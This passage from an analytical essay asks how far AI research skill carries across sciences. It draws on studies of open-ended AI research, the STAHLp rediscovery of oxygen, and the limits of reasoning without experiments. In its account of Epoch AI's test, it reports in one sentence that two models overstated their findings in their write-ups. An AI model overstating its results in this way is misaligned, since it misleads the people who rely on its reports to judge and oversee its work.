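It is much weaker evidence for the other two claims. Developers trained these models on every science they could. A model trained without mathematics might have found the enzyme system just as quickly, or it might have failed because it hadn't learned from mathematics how to search methodically. Nobody has built such a model at this scale. Kohli points out that AI can draw on genomics and high-energy physics at once, whereas hardly any person is expert in both. That would be very useful for connecting the two fields, but it could be true even if learning one didn't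 make the other easier to learn.

Bensinger's prediction has held up reasonably well so far. The narrow systems stayed within tasks that people had defined for them, and general models have made the broadest research contributions. However, nobody has spent a comparable sum trying to build a machine that does all of chemistry and nothing else.

### Where results are harder to check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Proving a theorem is verifiable because a program can check the proof, while judging whether a line of research is worth pursuing is open-ended because experts may disagree for years.

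Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answers, so developers can give a model enormous amounts of practice in mathematics and code. If that practice built a general ability to reason, performance on open-ended research should rise too. A widening gap between the two kinds of work suggests that much of the gain is limited to problems like those the model practised. But open-ended work is also harder to measure, so some improvement there may have gone unnoticed.

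*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested models on a task further from mathematics, asking them to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their findings in their write-ups.

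The result does not fit a simple division between checkable and open-ended work. Anyone can measure whether a training method helps, but each measurement takes money and time, whereas a model working on a proof can test an idea with very little of either. The time and money needed for checking may therefore matter as much as whether checking is possible.

Two newer models did better on Epoch AI's test but still did not fully solve it. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their improvement doesn't show that they were better at inventing methods.

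*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) avoided this problem by using two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. AI agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers, who understood the questions best, rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and these agents date from July 2026 or earlier. The failures are still informative because they happened even though language models know AI research extremely well and the agents could write the code.

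### Choosing the problem

Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, distinguish solving a scientific problem from working out what the problem is. They call the first the "easy problem", although it can be extremely hard. Someone first has to define the inputs, the desired outputs and how to score the answer, as AlphaFold's researchers did. In their view, great scientists are often unexceptional at solving problems and stand out for the problems they choose.

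Their example is a program called STAHLp, which appeared to rediscover oxygen. It started with two statements that chemists of the 1770s might have made:

1. Mercury consists of calx of mercury (the powder we call mercury oxide) and phlogiston.
2. Calx of mercury consists of mercury and a colourless gas.

Substituting the first statement into the second gives calx of mercury = calx of mercury + phlogiston + gas. Removing the calx from both sides leaves phlogiston and gas equal to nothing. The program detected this contradiction and searched for the change that would least affect its other statements. It added the gas to the first statement, and therefore concluded that mercury combines with a gas when it turns into calx.

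The reasoning is sound, but the programmers had already done the difficult part. They chose two facts from many conflicting observations. They also assumed that a gas could take part in a chemical reaction, which most chemists in continental Europe did not believe, and that matter can't vanish, which many people doubted. Antoine Lavoisier had to arrive at these ideas before anyone could pose the question this way.

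Battleday and Gershman concluded in 2024 that even the modest problem-finding of a graduate student was beyond existing AI. Models have changed a great deal since, and their argument doesn't show that a language model can't propose a good question. The 2026 successes don't refute their conclusion, because mathematicians had published the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture and OpenAI's 372 problems long before any model attempted them. Within a proof, though, a model has to pose smaller problems for itself, such as which intermediate statement to try to prove, and the odd construction Moshkovitz described suggests some skill at this.

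The ability to find research problems could in principle transfer from chemistry to geology but, like the judgement needed to explain a low yield, it may depend largely on remembered cases from one field.

### What reasoning can do without experiments

Mathematicians need little more than a library and a computer, but other sciences need observations or experiments. Astronomers can't experiment on stars, but telescopes provide them with millions of public observations. Materials scientists can run experiments, though each of GNoME's promising candidates must still be tested in a laboratory to establish its properties. Geologists often have only one incomplete sample of an event that won't recur.

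These differences limit what a chemistry expert can carry over to another science. Skill with a spectrometer helps with analysing minerals, but not with deciding where on a hillside to dig. Much of this is tacit skill, practical knowledge that people have but haven't written down. Delbrück, for example, needed Ellis to teach him how to work with viruses. A language model can't learn from text what nobody has written down, so it would need demonstrations, video or practice with a robot.

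Reasoning well about which experiments to run can partly make up for having few of them. Suppose a reaction has failed for one of 1,024 equally likely reasons. Testing the reasons one at a time takes about 512 experiments on average. If each experiment can rule out half of the remaining reasons, ten are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. So an experimenter who chooses experiments well might need only about a fiftieth as many as one who tests each reason in turn.

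Ten experiments is also the minimum that guarantees an answer, because a yes-or-no experiment can at best halve the possibilities, however intelligent its designer. If each one takes a growing season, running them one after another takes ten years. Running all ten at once could cut that to one season, but only if somebody can design each without knowing the results of the others and has ten fields to plant. Real experiments are also noisy, so some need repeating.

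Simulation helps most when scientists already know the laws. The quantum rules for how atoms bond are well understood but take a lot of computation to apply, and GNoME saves time by approximating them. No comparable set of equations predicts everything a new protein will do in a living cell, so a reasoner studying one soon has to wait for laboratory results.

Reasoning also can't recover measurements that nobody made. Before Lavoisier, chemists weighed the solids and liquids in a reaction but did not routinely measure the air, so the weights before and after rarely matched. A perfect reasoner with only their notebooks could have suspected that something was missing and might have suggested weighing the air, but someone would still have had to build the apparatus and take the measurements.

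Faster learning would be most valuable in sciences where data are this expensive, because each example saved is an experiment or field trip. The chemistry expert that needs 4,000 geology examples instead of 10,000 may save a few hours of computing if the examples are already in a database. If each example takes a day of fieldwork, it saves 6,000 days, but collecting the 4,000 it still needs would take 20 field parties 200 days.
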